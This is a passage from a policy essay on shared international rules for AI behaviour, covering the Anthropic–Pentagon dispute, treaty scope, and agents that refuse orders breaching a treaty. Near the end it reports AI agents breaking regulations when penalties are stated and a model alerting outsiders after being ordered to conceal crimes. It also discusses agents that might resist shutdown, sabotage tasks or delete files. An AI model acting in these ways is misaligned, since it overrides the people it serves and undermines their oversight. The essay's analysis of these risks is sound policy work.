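Lin set aside the first designation and blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In the second case, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that motive was irrelevant, because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, reasoning that the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI regulation.

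Katsas took seriously the danger that a model might refuse in a crisis. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the opinion on "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". The judges had raised the same worry at the hearing in May, where Katsas thought the model might still behave unpredictably and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

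The majority also answered Anthropic's point that deployed models never change. The Department needs new versions, and Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one through training. Lin had looked mostly at the installed model, which Anthropic could not change, whereas Katsas looked at the models that would follow it. Katsas's view fits a shared specification better, because states would have to renew their trust with every new model.

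Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny reports that she read the 2018 law as covering deliberate subversion, and did not think it covered honest, open enforcement of a contract's restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and receiving a designation.

The exclusion under the 2018 law remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the full court had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic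 blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal in the San Francisco case.

### A supplier's terms and a treaty's

The dispute clearly shows two of the six objections: the fear of a refusal in a crisis and the fear that outsiders will decide what the rules mean. It is much weaker evidence that the United States would refuse a reciprocal rule.

Anthropic's terms would have restrained only the US military, so b, the gain from rivals keeping the same rule, is zero in the test for joining. Using the invented figures for Leader, and leaving out the cost of inspections, the government would refuse because its expected loss of 30 exceeds its side benefits of 5. If a rival accepted the same limit, Leader could gain up to 40 more and would agree whenever its confidence in the rival was above 0.625, though it might struggle to reach that level without inspections.

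This reasoning suits autonomous weapons, where a rival's restraint could save American lives. It hardly applies to Anthropic's other limit, on domestic surveillance. The United States would gain little security if Chinese AI systems refused to watch Chinese citizens, so a government that wanted to use AI for surveillance at home would get almost nothing in return for agreeing not to. Major powers are therefore more likely to sign rules about what states do to each other than rules about what they do to their own citizens.

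The policy's wording leaves some room for a shared specification. Michael complained that Anthropic wanted terms going "beyond what is in the law". The US Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land, although courts will not enforce some of them until Congress passes legislation. A system that refused only to break treaties binding on the United States would therefore, on paper, allow every lawful use. But Hegseth would still have asked who decides whether a use is unlawful. Government lawyers normally decide that, and a model that reached its own conclusion during an operation would be taking the decision from them.

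The dispute also suggests how strongly a government may resist limits on its use of AI. Anthropic's limits were only written terms, and the software would not have stopped an officer who ignored them, but the Department still would not sign. Rules trained into a model's weights would be harder to ignore, so a government that feared losing control would have more reason to resist them.

### Other suppliers and the June directive

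In May 2026, eight companies accepted the Department of War's terms. *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle as companies that would deploy their AI on the Department's classified networks "for lawful operational use". DW noted that Anthropic was missing because of the dispute over safety restrictions.

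A company that holds out alone can therefore lose the business to its competitors. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars. If every supplier had to train on the same common core, no company would lose a contract by following its rules, because the Department could not get around them by switching suppliers. But that would also take away the remedy Hegseth relied on.

A company can accept "lawful" use and still supply a model that refuses some requests. If OpenAI's models on classified networks keep the company's hard rule against behaviour that could violate laws, the Department has bought systems that may refuse some orders on legal grounds. Unlike Anthropic's position, OpenAI's rule relies on existing law and adds no restrictions of its own.

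President Trump extended much of the Department's policy to the whole national security establishment in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, agencies must buy advanced models from several suppliers and ensure the systems they field are steerable and controllable. They must also prevent any company or other body from switching off, weakening or altering the AI that US forces rely on unless it has "prior approval".

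An international body with the power to send compulsory rule changes to American military systems would breach that requirement. But because the requirement refers to "prior approval", rules that the US government had agreed to, and updates that it had to approve before they took effect, might comply. This would protect American control but slow updates down, since any party could delay one by withholding its approval.

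A developer has less freedom to act on its own. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, reports that the directive instructs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. An American company that trained its models to follow international rules before the US government had accepted them could risk all its national security work. Persuading developers to adopt a shared specification before governments do is therefore unlikely to work for military AI in the United States.

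The same directive contains limits that the administration chose for itself. The White House promises that the national security agencies will never use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance of Americans. The last promise partly overlaps with Anthropic's rule, but it covers only unlawful surveillance, while Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance even where existing law might allow it. The government kept the power to decide, through its own legislation and legal advice, how far the promise goes.

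President Biden issued his memorandum on the same subject, NSM-25, in October 2024, and it was replaced less than two years later. The memorandum that replaced it says NSM-25 burdened the use of AI with "ideological mandates" and left the armed forces dependent on single suppliers. A president who could replace a predecessor's policy this quickly would notice losing some of that power if part of the policy were built into the models.

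### Refusing a world institution

The US government has been just as firm about international bodies. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a new scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel is meant to assess evidence and cannot order a government or a company to do anything, but the American delegate called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. At an AI summit in New Delhi the same month, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from enjoying the technology's benefits.

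The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reported that in late September the US government still opposed global controls, while China was still open to international oversight within the UN. A UN body on AI would give many states a say over a technology that a few American companies lead, so the objections about unequal loss and foreign influence over the rules both apply to the United States.

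The United States might still accept a rule agreed directly with China. The two states could write a common core of rules and interpret it through their own representatives, without involving other states. The evidence from the General Assembly counts strongly against having the UN write and interpret the rules, but much less against the rules themselves.

Governments can also reject an international text because it asks too little. The United States and the United Kingdom both declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but they gave different reasons. Vice President J. D. Vance had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder national security questions. A vaguer declaration might have been slightly more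 acceptable to the United States, but it would have given the British government more to object to.

### China's case for equal sovereignty

China's government presents itself as the defender of international governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, states that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system. It also says that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries where they operate. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters.

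There are fair reasons for this position. A country subject to American restrictions on advanced chips has good cause to worry that rules written by the leading AI countries will keep everyone else behind, and many developing countries share the concern. The position also serves China's interests, because China has a veto in the Security Council and can expect considerable support in the General Assembly, where every state has one vote. China uses equal sovereignty to argue both for joint rules and against outside interference.

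China already has something like a compulsory behaviour specification at home. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the state or harms national unity. A 2024 technical standard turned this into a test. Providers had to draw up one set of questions that a model should refuse and another that it should answer, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

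China's regulators have already set numerical standards for refusals and false refusals, which a drafter could borrow for a shared specification. The content of the rules is much harder to share. In July 2025, US President Trump signed an order against federal use of AI models with ideological biases or social agendas. Under a common rule about political neutrality, each government could claim that the other's models were breaking it. This is the clearest form of the objection about domestic values, and the easiest way to avoid it would be to leave political speech to the national layers.

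### Military AI

Civilian AI agreements often exempt defence, so governments have discussed military uses separately. The main forum is a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles. The principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. The signatories included Canada, France, Germany, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Ukraine, but not the United States or China.

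The declaration was not legally binding, and neither were its predecessors. The United States and China both supported the first, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the second, in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. A great power that supports such principles may not support them two years later, even though they are not binding.

Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the difficulty in A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government would like responsible limits on military AI but none wants to restrict itself while its adversaries carry on. Some delegates also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies, which had made a few governments reluctant to sign anything before they knew the US position. On Brekelmans's account, q, each state's confidence that its rivals would keep the rules, was too low. Twenty principles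 with no inspections could do little to raise it. A shared specification might do better, but only if states could check each other's models.

Talks on a binding rule have been going on for much longer in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. These talks work by consensus, so one state can block a decision. The United States and Russia have long argued that existing humanitarian law is enough and have resisted a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Their argument is reasonable, since that law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from soldiers, whatever the weapon. But the law can be hard to apply to a new weapon, for example when no person chose the individual target.

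China's position has been more ambiguous. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but a weapon would count as unacceptable only if it was lethal, acted without any human intervention, could not be switched off once started, killed indiscriminately, and could learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expected. Few armed forces would want a weapon with all five features, so China could sign such a ban and keep nearly every autonomous system it was likely to build. A shared specification could fail in the same way if a government accepted a rule and then defined its terms so narrowly that its AI systems never had to refuse anything.

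In the Geneva talks, governments protected their freedom to change policy and to act in a crisis. The talks came closer than the Anthropic dispute to a refusal of reciprocal rules, because a treaty would have bound rivals too. But the proposed rules concerned weapons, and would not have required states to train their own AI systems to refuse orders. A government might find that requirement more acceptable, because it could apply to fewer acts, or much less acceptable, because the refusal would be automatic. States can also leave a weapons treaty after consenting to it, as recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty show.

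In September 2026, Finland and Norway used their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models to ask that such models conform with international law. This is close to the purpose of treaty-following AI, but the call creates no legal obligation, and the states that most need to restrain each other are not leading it.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The most promising sign in 2026 concerned misuse of AI by third parties. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. This was one side's announcement of a future step, so it shows willingness more than agreement.

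The article argues that governments with very different political systems now worry about the same four dangers: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and autonomous systems that people cannot control. Some of their technical choices are also similar. South Korea's rules and a Chinese framework both use roughly 10²⁶ operations of training computation as a marker for the most advanced systems, and a draft bill in the US Congress aims for a similar marker. Leader and Follower could base their size limit on figures like these, so that neither would have to accept a limit the other had invented.

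The overlap has limits. Each government wrote its own rules and can change them without the others' agreement. The United States has also kept its federal scheme voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release, but the order rejects compulsory licensing. The administration may therefore be slow to accept a treaty that requires its companies to pass such a test.

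Bessent's protocol would also be easier to accept than the clause that Leader and Follower are considering, because neither government wants terrorists to use its best models. A rule against helping terrorists would rarely block an order that either government wanted to give, so p would be close to zero in the test for joining. A common core could start with such rules, which might give both countries some practice in checking each other's systems. But accepting them would be weak evidence of whether either country would let its AI refuse its own officials.

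In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement limited the two governments' own conduct, and each had an obvious interest in the other keeping to it. It included no inspections or rules on how to train models. It was probably easy to accept, since neither leader had shown any wish to give up that decision.

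## Choosing which rules to share

The agreement between Biden and Xi covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but most proposals for a shared specification cover more. Drafters have to decide what the rules forbid and which AI systems must follow them, and both choices affect what a state risks by joining. A government may risk more by accepting a narrow rule that applies to every AI system in the country than by accepting a broad one that applies only to its customs service.

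### How much law to include

The narrowest option is the clause Leader and Follower have left open, under which AI systems will not help violate the agreement that contains it. Its main attraction is that a government only has to train its systems to respect a promise it is making anyway. But the clause is only as clear as the text it refers to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, opens with a promise not to engage in or permit activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence. Other articles are supposed to describe those activities, but a system trained on the opening promise might refuse to help speed up a weather forecast, since faster computing can also advance AI. Leader and Follower would do better to tie their clause to specific limits, such as the one on model size.

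A second option is a short list of prohibited acts. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a military first strike. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention others, including supporting coups, breaking into important national data networks, attacking critical infrastructure, and automating AI research at an uncontrollable speed. Officials can compare the list with their own plans before they sign, and developers can write training examples for each item. But the list permits anything its drafters did not think of. Some items also hide large disagreements, as the first-strike rule does about self-defence.

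A broader rule would cover every treaty the state has joined, but this would give each state a different set of rules. For example, France joined the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and the United States never did, so an American system could help to plan a minefield but a French one could not. The rule would also give governments a reason not to sign future treaties, because each one would add to the orders that their AI systems refuse.

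The broadest option is to share all international law, including custom, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe the law requires it. The legal argument for this is good. Talita Dias, quoted by Maas and Olasunkanmi, points out that international law binds states whatever technology they use. A government that objected would seem to want permission to break the law.

The practical case is much weaker. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe experiments in which the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked AI models about customary law. The models correctly explained that custom has to be established from what states do and what they believe the law requires, and their answers looked plausible. But further questioning revealed that they had searched the general literature and relied on unsuitable sources, such as reports by non-profit organisations. A government would be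 justifiably angry if its system refused an order because of such a report. Maas and Olasunkanmi also concede that a full legal analysis before every action might need too much computing power, a problem that grows with the amount of law to check.

Some proposals go beyond law. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists individual rights and truthfulness, alongside upholding international agreements, as norms that states might want large-scale AI to promote. A truthfulness rule would again conflict with China's content regulations. A short list of acts, with a clause protecting specific limits, is probably the most that rivals could both understand and accept at first.

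### Rules that change after training

A narrow rule is not necessarily easier to train into a model, because the terms of an AI agreement will change. For example, the parties might have to lower Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap on the links between groups of chips as developers find ways to train models with less communication. They might also have to lower the limit on model size, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a dangerous level of ability.

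A developer training a model to follow a ban on biological weapons can write thousands of examples that will stay correct for as long as the model is in use. If the examples instead teach that a link of one megabit per second is allowed, and the parties later halve the limit, they all become wrong. The developer could retrain the model after each amendment, but this takes time, and older models still in service would keep applying the old limit.

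Treaty-following AI would look up the current text instead. Maas and Olasunkanmi note that the amount of text leading models can take in at once has grown about thirtyfold a year since mid-2023, so a treaty's length should not be an obstacle. But anyone who can replace the text can change the rule the AI follows. For example, a ministry that wanted to train an oversized model could show its system a forged amendment.

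Software companies guard against forged updates with cryptographic signatures, which prove who issued a file. Leader and Follower could both sign each amendment, and their systems could reject any text without both signatures. But ordinary software around the model would have to check the signatures, and the government restrained by the rule would usually control that software. A sensible compromise would be to train the permanent prohibitions into the weights and keep only the changeable numbers in a signed annex. A forged annex could then raise the size limit but not permit biological weapons.

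### Which systems the rules cover

Maas and Olasunkanmi set out three options for which AI agents the rules could cover: those a state uses in particular fields, all those it uses, or all those operating from its territory. Rules limited to a few fields are the easiest to accept but also the easiest to get around. If the science ministry's system refuses to help with an oversized training run, an official can ask the transport ministry's system instead. Maas and Olasunkanmi recognise this loophole but focus their analysis on the first option.

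Covering all state agents would stop that, but the official could still hire a contractor. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union, has useful wording in its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the first binding international treaty on AI. The convention applies to public authorities and to "private actors acting on their behalf". The Council's explanatory report says this phrase includes work done under government contracts.

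The official would still have two other routes. The official could download a model that a foreign company had released publicly and never trained on the common core. To prevent this, each state would have to promise not only to train its own systems on the common core but also not to use uncovered AI for government work. The official could also divide the job into pieces that look harmless, asking one system about compressing data and another about coordinating distant computers, and then combine the answers by hand. No choice of coverage would prevent this, because every system involved could already be following the rules.

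Covering all AI in the territory would close most of the gaps between organisations, but the rules would then apply to every university, company and household. The states that negotiated the Council of Europe convention avoided going this far. For private actors not working for the state, each party declares whether it will apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures", and it can change its declaration at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway chose to apply the principles and Ukraine chose other measures. The campaign group CAIDP complained in its *statement on AI Committee draft recommendation for Council of Europe AI Treaty* that the text did not fully cover the private systems with the greatest impact.

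Leader and Follower would find it hard to justify leaving out private systems altogether. If Leader's companies build its most capable models, Follower would be binding its own best systems in exchange for promises about Leader's weaker ones. A reasonable compromise would be to cover all state systems and any private system trained with more than an agreed amount of computation. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which several governments already use, would cover the most powerful models but not a shop's chatbot. The parties would have to lower the threshold as smaller models became more capable.

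### A common core with national layers

A rule belongs in the common core if another state's security depends on it. Leader has good reason to care whether Follower's systems help with biological weapons, but much less reason to care how they teach history. Rules about teaching can go in the national layers.

AI companies already make a similar distinction when they sell to governments. In 2025 OpenAI began offering to help countries build their own data centres and to give their citizens a customised ChatGPT. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that how much customisation OpenAI allowed would matter to countries choosing between American and Chinese AI.

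OpenAI set out limits on local versions of its AI in February 2026, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. A local version may adapt to a country's language, laws and culture, and the version in a pilot for Estonian students follows the local curriculum. But OpenAI says no deployment may enable severe harms such as terrorism, weapons of mass destruction, persecution or mass surveillance. In ChatGPT, localisation may change the tone of an answer but not "the substance or balance of facts". If a local law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

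The ban on enabling severe harms would cover a ministry's own service built on an OpenAI model, but the promise about facts would not, because it applies only to products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers. A shared specification could use the same two levels of strictness, and could borrow the disclosure rule by making each state disclose its national layer to the others. Borrowing OpenAI's whole list would be harder, because states have to agree on the rules, whereas OpenAI can set its own and turn away customers who object. For example, mass surveillance is on the list, but it was one of the two uses over which Anthropic and the Department of War fell out.

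#### Letting states apply the same rule differently

Some rules are important enough to share but hard to apply identically everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights addresses this problem with the margin of appreciation, the room it leaves national authorities to decide how a right applies in their own country. The leading case is *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976). A British court had convicted a publisher of obscenity over a schoolbook that discussed sex and drugs, although the book circulated freely in several other European countries. The Court found no violation of free speech. It reasoned that Europe had no uniform conception of morals and that national authorities were better placed than international judges to judge what their society required.

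The margin tends to be wide on questions of morals or national security and narrow where European states broadly agree, while the ban on torture allows no exceptions. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes a related approach, and its explanatory report gives parties "a certain margin of flexibility" in how they carry out the convention.

A shared specification could allow states no margin on biological weapons and a wide one on how a system should warn users about dangerous chemicals. But the Court decides how much margin a state has case by case, after the state has acted, and critics have long complained that its decisions are hard to predict. An AI system's rules have to be settled before it acts, so drafters would need to state which terms a government may define for itself and within what limits.

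National layers are also easier to combine with a core that contains only prohibitions, because a system can obey any number of prohibitions at once by declining to act. If the core also required the system to share technology with another state, and a national export law forbade the transfer, the system would have to break one of the rules.

### Exempting defence

The easiest way to make common rules acceptable is to leave out the armed forces. The Council of Europe convention excludes national defence entirely. A party also need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) called this security provision a "blanket exemption", and according to the convention's explanatory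 report, it applies whatever type of organisation carries out the work.

SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* described such exemptions as necessary to satisfy multiple nations. That is plausible for national security, but the drafters took the wording of the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which keeps defence outside the organisation's remit. The exclusion is therefore weak evidence that the same states would reject rules on military AI in a body with authority to discuss them.

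The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exemption for systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Because of the word "exclusively", a system that also has civilian uses remains subject to the Act for those uses. The Council of Europe's explanatory report treats dual-use systems in much the same way.

These exemptions may suit treaties meant mainly to protect people from their own governments and companies, but they are a poor fit for an agreement between rivals, because the systems Follower fears most are probably in Leader's armed forces and intelligence agencies. Either government could also move forbidden work into an exempt agency. If the science ministry's system refused to help with an oversized model, a defence laboratory could take over the project and call it military research.

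Civilian and military AI are also hard to separate when armed forces use versions of commercial models. A developer would need one version that followed the core and another that did not, and the second would worry the other state even if it was rarely used. Leader and Follower could instead exempt particular acts. Their systems could help with targeting, logistics and intelligence analysis, but would have to refuse to help any agency, military or civilian, train a model above the limit. This would protect most of what commanders want from AI while keeping military systems under the agreement.

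### Respect for sovereignty as a shared rule

Shared rules can protect sovereignty as well as require states to give some of it up. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into American model specifications. They point out that the United States has already promised this respect in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. An AI system trained on this principle would refuse to help threaten another country's survival.

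Patell and Guest propose this as a step the United States could take alone. If the same rule were in a common core, every party would give up some freedom and get some protection in return. That would raise b, a state's gain when its rivals keep the rules, particularly for a weaker state that fears domination.

In its modest form, the rule would only signal good intentions, since officials might get around it fairly easily. Patell and Guest think the signal would still have some value, but their own analysis of costly signals suggests this value would be small, because even an aggressive government could easily add a few sentences to a specification.

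The ambitious form would guarantee that no American AI system ever helped violate another state's sovereignty. That would require far more reliable training than developers have today, and other states would have to be confident that no secret systems existed. Even a perfect guarantee might not be enough, because an AI could help invent a better material or engine that people later used in a weapon without further help from AI. Preventing this would mean blocking much useful research.

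States would also disagree about what "sovereignty" covers. China regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so it would say that an American system violated the rule by helping to plan arms deliveries to the island, and the United States would disagree. Drafters also have to decide whom the rule protects. Maas and Olasunkanmi mention the governments of signatories, of allies, or of all states as possibilities. Protecting only signatories would give other states a reason to join, but might look like permission to interfere with those that stayed out. A list of forbidden acts, such as helping to overthrow another party's government, would avoid at least some of these arguments.

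### Depth against participation

In every choice so far, a stronger rule protects a state better but gives governments more reason to refuse it. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom wrote the best-known account of this problem, *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states might be keeping most of their treaties with little enforcement because the treaties asked for so little. Other scholars had concluded from the same record that enforcement mattered less than people thought. Downs and colleagues defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States usually have more to gain by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger enforcement.

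If they are right, good compliance with an easy rule, such as one against helping terrorists, is a poor guide to a harder one.

In a 1998 article, Downs and colleagues argued that a small group of states willing to accept deep commitments should start alone and admit others gradually. In 2004, Michael Gilligan showed that the trade-off depends on assuming that every member must adopt the same policy, and that it can disappear if members may take on different commitments. National layers allow such differences, but the common core can allow few. If Leader accepted a weaker limit on model size than Follower, Follower would lose much of what it had joined to get.

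In 2013, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues studied more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that more specific obligations were linked to lower participation, but monitoring and enforcement provisions were not. This suggests that drafters who need more members should cut rules before they weaken inspections. The result may not fully apply to AI, because an inspector measuring pollution learns fewer secrets than one examining a military AI model.

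The Council of Europe convention shows that weakening rules does not guarantee that states will join. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traced its drafting and found that the protection it offered was reduced during the negotiations. A preparatory study had favoured a general framework partly because states would be more willing to be bound by one. By 23 October 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database, 20 states and the European Union had signed, but only the European Union had ratified. The convention needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. A stricter text might have attracted even less support, so the concessions may still have helped.

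The test for joining shows the trade-off in numbers. Suppose that Follower's confidence in Leader, q, is 0.3, and that narrowing a rule lowers the chance that it blocks something Follower values, from 0.1 to 0.03, but also lowers Follower's gain from Leader's restraint, from 100 to 60.

| | Broad rule | Narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 0.3 × 100 + 5 = 35 | 0.3 × 60 + 5 = 23 |
| Expected costs | 0.1 × 300 + 10 = 40 | 0.03 × 300 + 10 = 19 |
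| Follower's decision | Refuse | Join |
| Confidence Follower needs | Above 0.35 | Above about 0.23 |

Follower now joins, but it gets only 60% of the protection the broad rule would have given, even if Leader complies fully. If Follower's confidence later rose above 0.525, it would be better off under the broad rule. This supports starting with a narrow core and extending it as trust grows.

Leader may not want to extend the narrow rule. If Leader's own gain from restraint falls in the same proportion, from 40 to 24, the narrow rule reduces the confidence Leader needs from 0.875 to about 0.58. But the broad rule is then worse for Leader than the narrow one at every level of confidence. With full confidence on both sides, widening the rule would leave Leader 5 worse off and Follower 19 better off, so Follower would have to offer Leader something in return.

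### A sample core

The following five clauses are a sketch of what Leader and Follower might negotiate over. No government has proposed them.

1. The system will not help anyone to train a model above the agreed size without approval, or to evade the agreed limits on links between groups of chips. The latest annex signed by both parties gives the current figures.
2. The system will not help anyone to make or obtain biological or chemical weapons.
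3. The system will not launch a nuclear weapon unless a human has decided to use it.
4. Unless the parties are at war with each other, the system will not help either of them to overthrow the other's government or to disable its power, water or hospital systems.
5. These rules apply to every AI system that a party's public authorities use, including for defence, and to every system that private bodies use on their behalf. They also apply to any other system in a party's territory trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

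Under the first clause, the university laboratory would get help, because training small models over slow connections is lawful. An official could exploit this by presenting an oversized project as research on small models.

The second and third clauses should be the easiest to accept. Most states have already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty, and the third clause resembles what Biden and Xi agreed. This clause is weaker than a ban on first strikes because a human could still order one, but it avoids the argument about what counts as self-defence.

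The fourth clause names specific acts, which are easier to recognise than breaches of a general promise to respect sovereignty. It would probably meet the most resistance, because states prepare for attacks on infrastructure long before a war. The United States, for example, has accused Chinese state hackers of entering American networks so that they could disrupt essential services in a future conflict. If the clause put the whole agreement at risk, the parties could exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies from it while still applying the first clause to them.

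The sketch leaves surveillance, political speech and truthfulness to the national layers. It also leaves out benefit sharing, which the governments could promise each other directly in the treaty. A rule that systems must never help build a successor that lacks the core clauses would make the core more durable, but it would bring back the danger Patell and Guest describe of locking in a mistake.

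## Ranking the shared rules against a government's orders

The sample core lists things that Leader's and Follower's AI systems will not do, and an official will eventually order a system to do one of them. Maas and Olasunkanmi's *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that the treaty take priority in such a conflict, so the agent serves its government loyally and refuses only actions that would breach the treaty. In terms of OpenAI's chain of command, the common core would sit at the top, where no customer can override it, and the government's orders would come directly below.

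A treaty-following system can loyally do most of what its government would ask. In Leader's foreign ministry, it could help plan sanctions against Follower, look for weak points in Follower's negotiating position, or draft Leader's notice of withdrawal from the treaty. None of this breaches the sample core, and the system has no duty to be fair to Follower or to promote the treaty's aims.

The law already treats human agents, such as brokers and lawyers, in much the same way. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) concludes from agency law that developers should train AI agents to be loyal to their principal except when an action violates the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes O'Keefe and colleagues' reason for the exception, which is that if agents had no legal duties of their own, principals could profit unfairly from harm their agents did to others. Within a country, courts can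 punish both the principal and the agent for breaking the law. Often no court can do the same to a state, so more depends on the agent refusing unlawful orders.

### Four other ways to respond

Designers could tell an agent to do something else when an order conflicts with the treaty. Suppose again that an official in Follower's science ministry asks for help training an oversized model without the inspectors noticing.

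The agent could weigh the national interest against the rule, and break the treaty if enough was at stake. Governments often reason this way, so they might find it natural. But Leader would gain little assurance from an agent that Follower had trained to decide when Follower's interests came first. Spelling out the sanctions for a breach might not help either. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as purchasing chatbots for a company. Each had an environmental regulation in its system prompt and a list of suppliers, with certified suppliers costing nearly twice as much as uncertified ones. Stating the penalty for a violation could turn the legal duty into a cost-benefit calculation that favoured breaking the rule.

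A second possibility is for the agent to warn the official and then obey. This hardly burdens the government, and it has some value because an official who has read a written warning cannot later claim ignorance. But the oversized model still gets trained, and Leader never sees the warning.

The agent could also refer the order to a human, such as the ministry's lawyer, and do what that person decides. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) says that such systems should probably consult human lawyers sometimes, but warns that doing so for every legal question would make them much less efficient. A bigger problem is that the lawyer works for the government that gave the order. If the lawyer can approve anything, Follower can still breach the treaty and only needs the lawyer's approval to do so. Referral therefore makes more sense for doubtful orders than for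 clear breaches.

Finally, the agent could refuse and report the order to Leader. This would protect Leader best, because an official whose order is silently refused can still give the job to human engineers. But Follower would have a system in its ministries that could contact a rival whenever it thought it had seen a breach, and a misreading could lead it to reveal secrets. Leader's spies could also feed it forged orders and see what it reported. This worry has some basis in how models behave. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a chief executive ordered AI agents to help cover up crimes, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes tried to warn other employees or the authorities.

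### Why governments may accept refusal alone

When an AI system refuses an order, the government loses only the system's help with that task. It can still use people, look for a lawful method, or leave the treaty. A system that might also report, obstruct or punish its government would expose it to losses that nobody could estimate in advance. That difference could determine whether a government worried about foreign influence over its AI signs the treaty.

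A specification should therefore forbid the agent, when it refuses, from deleting files, locking officials out or resisting being switched off. It should also require the agent to say that it is refusing. An agent that pretended to help while deliberately working badly would prevent the breach just as well, but the government could then never be sure that its other work was honest. Anthropic's constitution similarly says that Claude may decline a task as a conscientious objector but should not lie or sabotage. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that the agent can suggest another way to reach the same goal.

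Stopping partway through a task can do harm. If an agent suddenly refuses to continue when it has half finished moving a convoy or restarting a power grid, the result may be more dangerous than if it had completed the job or never started. Maas and Olasunkanmi would have the agent check each goal before accepting it and each action before taking it, which should catch most problems early. For the rest, the parties could require the agent to bring the task to a safe stopping point and then hand it to a person.

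### How the agent checks an order

In Maas and Olasunkanmi's design, the agent writes out its legal reasoning before it acts. Suppose the treaty sets the acceptable risk of a breach at 10%, and Leader's navy asks its system for a better way to compress data sent between two of its data centres. The percentages below are invented.

1. **Spot the issue.** The treaty limits links between groups of chips, and each data centre contains such groups, so the request may raise a treaty question.
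2. **Find the provision.** The first clause of the sample core says that the system will not help anyone to evade the agreed limits.
3. **Rank the readings.** "Evade" might mean sending more data than the cap allows. It might also mean defeating the cap's purpose, by compressing a large training run until it fits. The system gives the narrow reading 80% and the wide one 20%. If the text leaves it unsure, it can consult other international law or earlier rulings by a body attached to the treaty.
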